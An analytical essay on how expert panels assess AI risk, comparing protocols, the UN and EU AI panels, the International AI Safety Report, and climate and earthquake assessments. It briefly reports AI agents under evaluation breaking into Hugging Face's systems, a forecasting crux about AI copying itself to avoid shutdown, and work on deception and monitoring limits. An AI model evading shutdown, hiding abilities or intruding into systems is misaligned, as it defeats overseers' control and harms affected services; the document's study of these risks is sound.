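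*Prominent but Less Productive* (Leahey, Beckman and Stanko, 2017) analyzed data on almost 900 individual scientists and their 32,000 articles. Scientists whose work crossed more disciplines published fewer papers, but those papers received more citations.

None of these studies measured accuracy. A project that publishes less may have checked its results more carefully, and a much-cited paper may be wrong. For a risk panel, lower output means a later report or fewer questions answered, which is a loss if a government needs an answer by a certain date. Lower output affects accuracy only indirectly, when a panel spends so long agreeing on definitions that it has too little time to examine the evidence.

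### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

To test how far a long and careful discussion can settle a disagreement about AI, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They held very different views on whether AI would cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation by 2100. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

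Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the sceptics and the concerned participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. If the averages were close to these medians, the participants spent about 1,200 hours in total.

| Median estimate | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
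| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at most economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The two sides barely changed their views, and many participants said that the changes they did make had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard. The 2022 tournament had also ended without much convergence, but this time the institute could rule out some simple explanations, because participants had spent enough time on the task and each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

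The institute asked participants to find "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. Such modest figures are logical, because someone who expects a future answer to move their forecast a long way in a known direction should move it already.

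Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both sides expected very capable AI this century and gave similar odds of severe harm over a thousand years, but the concerned group expected the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole thousand years. The sceptics also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone would remain difficult, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often meant extinction for less intelligent ones.

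The groups also differed in how much they trusted theoretical arguments with several steps. Sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. One reader of the institute's summary suggested that this difference might come from the positions more than from the people who hold them, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory of why it will happen.

This discussion was between people with opposing estimates, so it doesn't show how economists and engineers with milder differences would respond to each other. Participants' views also depended on their peers, since one of the most informative cruxes for both sides was whether people in their own group would change their minds. The organiser of a panel that discusses AI catastrophe for a few days shouldn't expect its members to converge, and if they do, the organiser should ask whether they found new evidence or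 just wanted to finish. The discussion did produce a list of observations that each side agreed would count against its own view, which an average of 0.12% and 20% would have hidden.

### Language models in place of people

Nobody appears to have randomly assigned people to single-field and mixed groups and compared the groups before and after discussion. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, did something similar with language models. They used 202 forecasting tournament questions on subjects such as politics and economics. The answers were known by the time of the analysis but came too late to be in the models' training data.

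Each group had three members, either one each of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5 or three copies of the same model. The researchers prepared three pieces of background information for each question. In some groups every member got all three pieces, and in others each member got a different one. Each model made a forecast, read the other two forecasts and the reasons for them, and then forecast again. The group's answer was the median. These are the average Brier scores:

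| Group | Information | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same | 0.162 | 0.153 |
| Three different models | Divided | 0.153 | 0.145 |
| Three copies of one model | Same | 0.171 | 0.177 |
| Three copies of one model | Divided | 0.169 | 0.170 |

Discussion helped the mixed groups a little but did not help the copies. Only the change in the first row is statistically significant, and it narrowly misses significance after a standard correction for four comparisons. Comparing the rows with each other is a better test. When all members had the same information, mixed groups gained 0.016 more from discussion than copies did, a difference that chance does not easily explain. When the information was divided, the difference was smaller and could well be due to chance.

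Variety may explain this pattern, but the models also probably differed in skill. On the questions assigned to them, copies of Gemini made clearly worse forecasts than copies of the other two models, and their forecasts got even worse after they discussed the questions with each other. In a mixed group, Gemini could draw on more accurate forecasts from the other two models, which may explain the improvement whether or not those models reasoned differently.

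The experiment also couldn't test the main reason for bringing disciplines together, which is to pool their knowledge. The background information did not measurably improve the models' first forecasts, so the models had little to gain by sharing it. Schneider and Schramm suggest that the summaries, which a language model wrote from forecasters' comments, may have lost important details.

The result applies to people only in a limited way. These models came from rival companies but were probably trained on much of the same text, so their differences are more like those between two well-read generalists than those between a lawyer and an engineer. They also don't defer to a professor, defend their reputations or get tired, and they exchanged written arguments only once. The finding about copies applies more readily to people, because those who already reason alike and know the same things have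 little to tell one another and may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

### Protocols that structure the discussion

Face-to-face discussion between experts creates further problems. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, warns that junior experts may defer to senior ones, that a forceful person may dominate, and that seeking consensus can make a group overconfident. Averaging private answers avoids these problems but prevents experts from sharing knowledge. Several protocols are designed to let experts share knowledge while limiting these problems.

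The value of a Delphi exercise depends on what the organiser sends back to panellists between rounds. Bolger and Wright (2016), in *Use of expert knowledge to anticipate the future*, argue that people improve their answers mainly when they see others' reasons. A panellist who sees only the average learns that others disagree, but not whether they know something the panellist doesn't. A virologist on a panel of computer scientists might then move towards the majority even when the virologist's original answer was better.

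The IDEA protocol is a version of Delphi with two rounds and more conversation. The name stands for its four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Members research the question alone, sometimes for a couple of weeks, and privately submit an estimate with reasons. For a quantity, each gives a lowest and a highest plausible value, then a best guess, then a level of confidence that the range contains the truth.
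2. **Discuss.** A facilitator shows everyone the group's estimates and reasons. Members compare evidence, question each other and clear up differences in how they understood the question, without having to agree.
3. **Estimate.** Each member privately submits a second estimate.
4. **Aggregate.** The organiser combines the second estimates, with equal weights or with performance weights.

The first step keeps people's judgments independent, because nobody has heard the others yet. The third step lets people change their minds without conceding in public, or keep their original views.

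In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol on 76 people with varying knowledge of the Great Barrier Reef. They randomly divided the participants into eight groups and asked them to predict 14 measurements of the reef's future condition. When the measurements came in, the groups' pooled estimates were almost always better than individuals' estimates, and discussion had improved both. Discussion helped partly by clarifying ambiguous questions, which should be especially useful to people whose fields use the same word differently. Schneider and Schramm cite two other studies in which discussion improved experts' calibration even though the experts all had the same background material.

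However, by the second round of an IDEA exercise, people have also had more time to think. To isolate the effect of discussion, an organiser would need a comparison group that reconsiders its answers without talking. The hidden-profile experiments suggest testing another change. IDEA shows members each other's estimates and reasons together, but a facilitator could circulate the reasons first and hold back the estimates until members had discussed the evidence.

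Another protocol, SHELF, goes further and asks the group for a joint answer. Members first write down private judgments, then reveal and debate them. Finally, they agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, which is easier than persuading everyone to hold the same view. Beforehand, members read a dossier of all the important evidence, which they can add to. This shares many facts that only one member knew and that the group might otherwise overlook in discussion.

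O'Hagan describes a SHELF workshop that gives an idea of how much time discussion takes. In 2014, a statistician, an epidemiologist, a health policy analyst, a director of public health and a health service official met for a day to estimate how many long-term illnesses older people in Britain would have in 2035. Training, a practice exercise and a review of the evidence took all morning, and the group started on the real question at 2:15 p.m. Without such preparation, experts may misunderstand the task. When the European Food Safety Authority first tried a Delphi exercise with probabilities, it emailed the instructions, and the answers showed that experts had either not read or not understood them.

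O'Hagan says that nobody can tell which protocol is the most accurate. Finding out would require randomly assigning a large number of real experts to different protocols and having them answer many questions in their own fields whose answers later became known. It is simpler to check whether discussion was worth the time for a single panel. Members can record private estimates before and after they talk, and if some of the questions have answers within a year or two, the organiser can score and compare the two rounds.

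## The record of interdisciplinary assessment bodies

Governments often get advice on AI risk from bodies whose members meet over months or years and write reports together. Three of these now cover AI: a United Nations panel, the group behind the *International AI Safety Report*, and a panel that advises the European Commission. No one has scored their judgments against outcomes, and no single-discipline panel has answered the same questions. Older work on climate change and earthquakes allows two partial checks, because a climate panel's projections can now be compared with decades of measurements, and two rival earthquake studies covered the same places.

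### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to three-year terms in February 2026. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to Secretary-General António Guterres, who then proposed a list to the Assembly. Members serve in a personal capacity and come from 37 countries, with no more than two from any one country.

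The panel is much less varied by discipline than by nationality. These counts rest on the short biographies in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*:

| Main field | Members |
|---|---|
| Computing and AI | 31 |
| Physics | 2 |
| Journalism, philosophy, children's rights, medicine, economics, AI governance | 1 each |
| Unclear from the biography | 1 |

Some of these classifications are judgement calls. The economist, Leslie Teo, now runs AI products, and one of the computer scientists, Martha Palmer, also works in linguistics. The computing group is broad, with people who study algorithms, language, the design of software for users, and AI's effects on society. Even so, two members picked at random have a 60% chance of both coming from computing. The UN sorts members' backgrounds into core technical AI, applied AI and safety, and policy and ethics, but a computer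 scientist could do any of these kinds of work.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report in July. It covers seven domains:

- AI science and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
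- management, governance and reliability

One economist and one physician provide limited expertise for this range of topics, and no member's biography mentions agriculture or biosecurity. The members could read about subjects they didn't know, and the report cites 386 sources. But they had little time. They first met in March, held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online, and wrote the text in about a month and a half.

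The panel gives no probabilities or confidence ratings of its own in the report. It writes, for example, that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It describes short-term, medium-term and long-term paths for AI without giving dates. The economics section quotes other people's forecasts, which range from almost no effect on productivity to a tenfold rise in output.

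The panel comes close to a forecast in one sentence, where it writes that AI agents will soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks if progress continues at the same rate. The 27-hour tasks that METR reported in November are more than three working days long, so the panel was right about days, but "soon" is too vague to check its timing.

The same is true of its warning that reliable ways of controlling highly autonomous AI do not exist. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In a brief on the incident, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all occurred together in a real system. The incident fits the July warning, but the warning gave no probability, so a summer without such an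 incident would not have shown it to be wrong.

The report has at least one mistake that a panel with more economists might have caught, though a careful editor might have caught it too. The main text cites a large survey for the estimate that AI will add about 1.2% a year to American productivity by 2030. According to the panel's footnote, 1.2% is the forecast for productivity growth from all causes.

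### Consensus and independence

At the launch, the panel's co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist, called its findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". In the United Nations transcript, she explains that 40 people who have to agree move towards a middle position, and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. If so, the text probably understates how worried the average member is, and it would be a mistake to read it as the panel's best estimate.

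The report's disclaimer, however, calls the text a "broad consensus" and says that no member has to endorse every point. Some points may therefore have been included over a member's objections, and readers can't tell which ones.

Five researchers at Umeå University made this complaint within days. The panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, and Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argue that it smoothed the disagreement over. They want competing views set out side by side, with calibrated language for the strength of the evidence. They also object that the panel warns against letting developers assess their own systems, then relies heavily on developers' evidence. (Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.)

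Tucker and colleagues suspect that the panel's membership influenced its choice of topics. They think it overemphasizes the most advanced AI and catastrophe, in line with the research interests of some of its best-known members. Their suspicion is plausible, since the panel has not explained how it ranked its topics. But four of the seven domains are mainly about AI's uses and its effects on people and society, so the topics are less lopsided than they imply.

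Critics have also questioned the panel's independence. Its donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, and the report doesn't give the amounts. Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations of members' interests. Oweke points out in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four members work mainly for big American technology companies. The biographies list Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce.

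In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The panel's general defence, given in its July report, is that every member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, that UN rules of conduct apply to all members, and that the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on matters of substance.

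These rules deal with orders, but someone can obey them all and still see AI much as their employer or funder does. The greater risk to accuracy is that several members lean the same way for the same reason, because adding members won't remove a shared bias. None of the critics has shown that a conflict of interest changed a finding, and Tucker and colleagues say explicitly that they are not alleging capture. Published declarations would at least let outsiders look for a pattern.

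### The International AI Safety Report and the EU panel

The *International AI Safety Report* has a looser structure, with many contributors and one chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The EU panel is a standing committee that advises the European Commission's AI Office under the AI Act and can alert it to systemic risks. The Commission recruited 60 experts for renewable two-year terms, with at most three nationals of any country, and preferred the under-represented gender when candidates were equally qualified.

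| | UN panel | Safety report, 2026 | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 40 members | More than 100 contributors | 60 members |
| Expertise sought | AI and related fields | A range of disciplines | Mostly the testing and security of AI models |
| Disagreement | Broad consensus, with no record of who objected to what | Writers weigh comments and the chair decides | No rule in the Commission's public description |

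The Commission asked for more specific knowledge than the UN did. Its list includes model capability evaluation, risk assessment methods, technical safeguards, misuse, cyberattacks, the security of AI companies, new systemic risks, and the measurement of computing power. Law and economics are not on the list, but the panel includes the legal scholar Michèle Finck and the economist Jakub Growiec, as well as a biosecurity specialist, Cassidy Nelson. The Commission publishes each member's declaration of interests.

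Of the three bodies, the EU panel may be the easiest to score. On October 9, 2026, it held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of AI models, the limits of monitoring models, and AI that improves itself. If it issues dated alerts about particular models, researchers could later count how many alerts came before a real problem and how many problems came without an alert.

The safety report has been the most open about disagreement, at least in its 2024 interim edition. Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* describes how that edition set out differing opinions on the likelihood of extreme risks, such as AI-enabled terrorism. Differing opinions are more useful to a government than agreed wording, but they would be more useful still with the number of experts who held each view and the probabilities they gave.

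Agreement among the three bodies should carry little weight, because their reports share a leading author and much of their evidence, so a mistake in one can easily appear in the others. Bengio chairs the safety report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU one. The UN panel cites the 2026 safety report repeatedly and borrows its idea of an "evidence dilemma".

The outside assessors who now work within AI companies come from a narrower range of fields. In "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. OpenAI named four organisations in "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026): METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR measures what models can do, Apollo Research tests them for deception, and the other two develop ways to understand models' behaviour and inner workings.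 All of this is technical AI research, whatever the individual assessors studied. It suits questions such as whether a model hides its abilities, but is a weaker basis for judging the model's effect on jobs or elections, or how a criminal would use it. The assessors also overlap with the other bodies, since Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, sits on the EU panel.

### Climate projections and what happened

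The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has published assessments since 1990. Its authors include physicists, ecologists and economists, and some of its projections are old enough to check.

| Quantity | Projected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Warming after 1990, per decade | 0.3°C | About 0.2°C |
| Sea-level rise, 1993 to 2011, per year | 2.0 mm | 3.2 mm |
| Shrinkage of September Arctic sea ice, 1953 to 2006, per decade | 2.5% | 7.8% |

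The warming figure comes from a scenario in the IPCC's 1990 report with no new climate policies. It was too high largely because greenhouse gases built up more slowly than the scenario assumed; the physics was more accurate. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007, including several from the IPCC. Ten matched the measured warming, and 14 did once the researchers accounted for the actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences.

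The other two rows show errors in the opposite direction. *Comparing Climate Projections to Observations up to 2011* (Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave, 2012) makes the sea-level comparison. *Arctic Sea Ice Decline* (Stroeve, Holland and colleagues, 2007) makes the sea-ice comparison, using the average of the models behind the IPCC's 2007 report. The sea-ice figures show how well those models reproduced the past, so they are not strictly a forecast.

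Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue in *Climate Change Prediction* that such underestimates are systematic. Scientists value restraint, scepticism and a dispassionate tone, so they ask for more evidence before accepting a dramatic result than a mild one. A scientist who raises a false alarm also risks more embarrassment than one who is too cautious. Brysse and colleagues call the resulting bias "erring on the side of least drama". Their examples include sea level, the Antarctic ice sheet and, before the IPCC existed, the loss of ozone over Antarctica.

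The IPCC's 2007 report projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. This headline range left out a serious risk, that ice would flow into the sea faster in future, because the report's writers could not settle on a figure for it. In *The Rapid Disintegration of Projections* (2012), O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer used interviews and IPCC documents to work out why. They attributed the omission partly to new evidence that had made the ice sheets look less predictable, and partly to how the IPCC had chosen people for its writing groups and how those people worked together.

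There are good objections to the charge of systematic caution. The 1990 report overestimated warming, and later temperature projections were not consistently low. The 2007 report stated what its sea-level range omitted and did not rule out higher values. The IPCC has also overstated risks, most famously in 2007, when one chapter stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. A list of underestimates can't establish a general bias, because anyone who looks for them will find some.

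The evidence fits a narrower claim, that the IPCC did well where it had good models and worse where it understood a process poorly and had to agree on whether to include it. Most catastrophic risks from AI are poorly understood, which is a reason to take Ressa's remark about the floor literally. The IPCC later found a partial remedy that kept its central estimate credible without hiding the extreme one. Its 2021 report gave a likely range for sea level rise and stated separately that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high.

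None of this shows whether the IPCC's mix of disciplines helped, because there has never been an IPCC made up only of physicists.

### Two earthquake studies of the same sites

In the late 1980s, two teams estimated the risk of earthquakes at nuclear power plants in the central and eastern United States, where strong earthquakes are rare and experts have to use their judgment where data are missing. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did one study for the government regulator, and the Electric Power Research Institute, which the power companies fund, did the other.

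The studies organised their experts differently. Livermore questioned experts individually, 11 on where and how often earthquakes start and five on how strongly the ground shakes at a distance. The institute set up six mixed teams of geologists, seismologists and geophysicists, and each team had to agree on its own account of where earthquakes start. It handled ground shaking separately, with a small set of models.

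For many plants, Livermore's average estimate of the yearly chance of damaging shaking was far above the institute's, while their medians were much closer. This was largely because one of Livermore's five shaking experts favoured a model that predicted much stronger shaking than the others did, and a single very high estimate can raise an average a lot. If five experts put the yearly chance at 1, 1, 2, 3 and 100 in 100,000, the average is about 21 and the median is 2. Without the last expert, the average would be below 2. Livermore published some results both with and without its fifth expert. When it questioned its experts again a few years later, its averages fell substantially.

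The comparison doesn't support crediting the institute's mixed teams with the better answer. The two studies also differed in their shaking models, questions and sponsors, and power companies had an obvious interest in low figures. Outcomes won't soon show which study was more accurate, and the outlying expert could have been right. If 60 plants each face a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, there is an 84% chance that none of them will see such shaking in 30 years. If the true chance is ten times smaller, that rises to 98%, so 30 years without such shaking would be unsurprising either way.

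The regulator, the Department of Energy and the institute then asked a group called the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) what had gone wrong. In *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (1997), the committee put much of the trouble down to procedure and proposed a new one:

1. The organisers separate the experts' roles. A proponent argues for a particular model, a resource expert supplies data, and an evaluator weighs all the models impartially.
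2. The evaluators meet in workshops, question the proponents and challenge one another's reasoning.
3. A named person or small team, the integrator, combines the results and answers for them. The aim is to represent the range of views that informed specialists would hold after seeing all the evidence, without forcing anyone to agree.
4. Independent reviewers follow the whole process and can object while there is still time to change it.

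The committee did not want the integrator to apply any fixed formula, including equal weights. An outlying view stays in if its holder can defend it as an evaluator, but the integrator may give it less weight if its holder only argues as a proponent. The reviewers matter because this approach relies heavily on the integrator's judgment. The committee also set out four levels of effort, so that a minor question doesn't need a full panel.

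The procedure made disagreements easier to trace, and the former rivals later sponsored a joint study of earthquake sources, published in 2012. Nobody knows whether it made the estimates more accurate, for the same reason that nobody knows which of the original studies was closer. The episode does show that two competent groups can study the same sites and reach very different averages, and that one expert and a rule for averaging can account for much of the gap. An AI panel that publishes one average should therefore also publish the median and the individual estimates.

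### Legitimacy, trust and use

Accuracy is only one reason to build a broad panel. A government is more likely to act on a report if it had some say in who wrote it and if the report covers its own circumstances. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says that too much government involvement damages a panel's scientific credibility, while too little can make its findings irrelevant to policy. During the talks on the UN panel, developing countries wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding it, and richer countries firmly opposed this.

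Fairness aside, regional representation can also improve a panel's coverage. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in a sentence about a patient's treatment. It also describes how an AI-powered scam in East Africa might use local languages and mobile payment services that safeguards designed elsewhere aren't suited to. People who work in these places are more likely to notice such problems, whatever their discipline. Evidence also differs by country. Employment of young American workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by about 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect.

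Geographical breadth does not produce disciplinary breadth. The UN filled its 40 seats from 37 countries, but 31 of those seats went to people from computing. If each country puts forward its most eminent AI specialist, a panel can represent many countries while its members all reason from the same discipline. An organiser who wants both kinds of breadth has to set targets for both, and every additional target leaves fewer candidates for each seat. With 2,600 candidates, this probably reduces accuracy only a little, especially since nobody measured the candidates' accuracy. The loss would be larger on a panel of ten.

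Political agreement can also restrict what a panel may assess. The General Assembly limited the UN panel to non-military matters, so its report leaves out autonomous weapons. Specialists in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues put cyberattacks and weapons among the most severe risks from AI. Choosing different members could not have fixed this omission, because it comes from the mandate. Governments may well have needed the limit to agree on a panel at all, but the omission is not evidence of how dangerous the weapons are.

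Assessments are more useful to policymakers when they are finished quickly. The UN panel had to finish before a meeting of governments in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. The IPCC spends six or seven years on each assessment, which allows several rounds of review, and governments then approve its summary for policymakers line by line. An AI report that took that long would be badly out of date. The UN panel's shorter briefs are quicker still but, as Oweke notes, go through less scrutiny. For AI, a fast report that marks its weakest findings is probably better than a slow one, but the UN panel's preliminary report doesn't grade its findings.

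The need for public trust is a reason to keep people with conflicts of interest off assessment bodies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government, alongside a council of 40 member states. Separating the two would have kept the need to represent countries from determining who assessed the evidence. However, the proposal described all its experts as technical, so it would not have made the panel more diverse by discipline.

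Excluding everyone from industry also deprives a panel of what company staff know about systems that outsiders haven't seen. That knowledge could have helped the panellists who doubted that AI would soon solve a Millennium Prize problem. A panel could adapt the SSHAC procedure to get such information without giving companies a vote. Staff from AI developers would serve as resource experts or proponents, sharing their data and defending their claims, and people without a stake in the answer would make the estimates.
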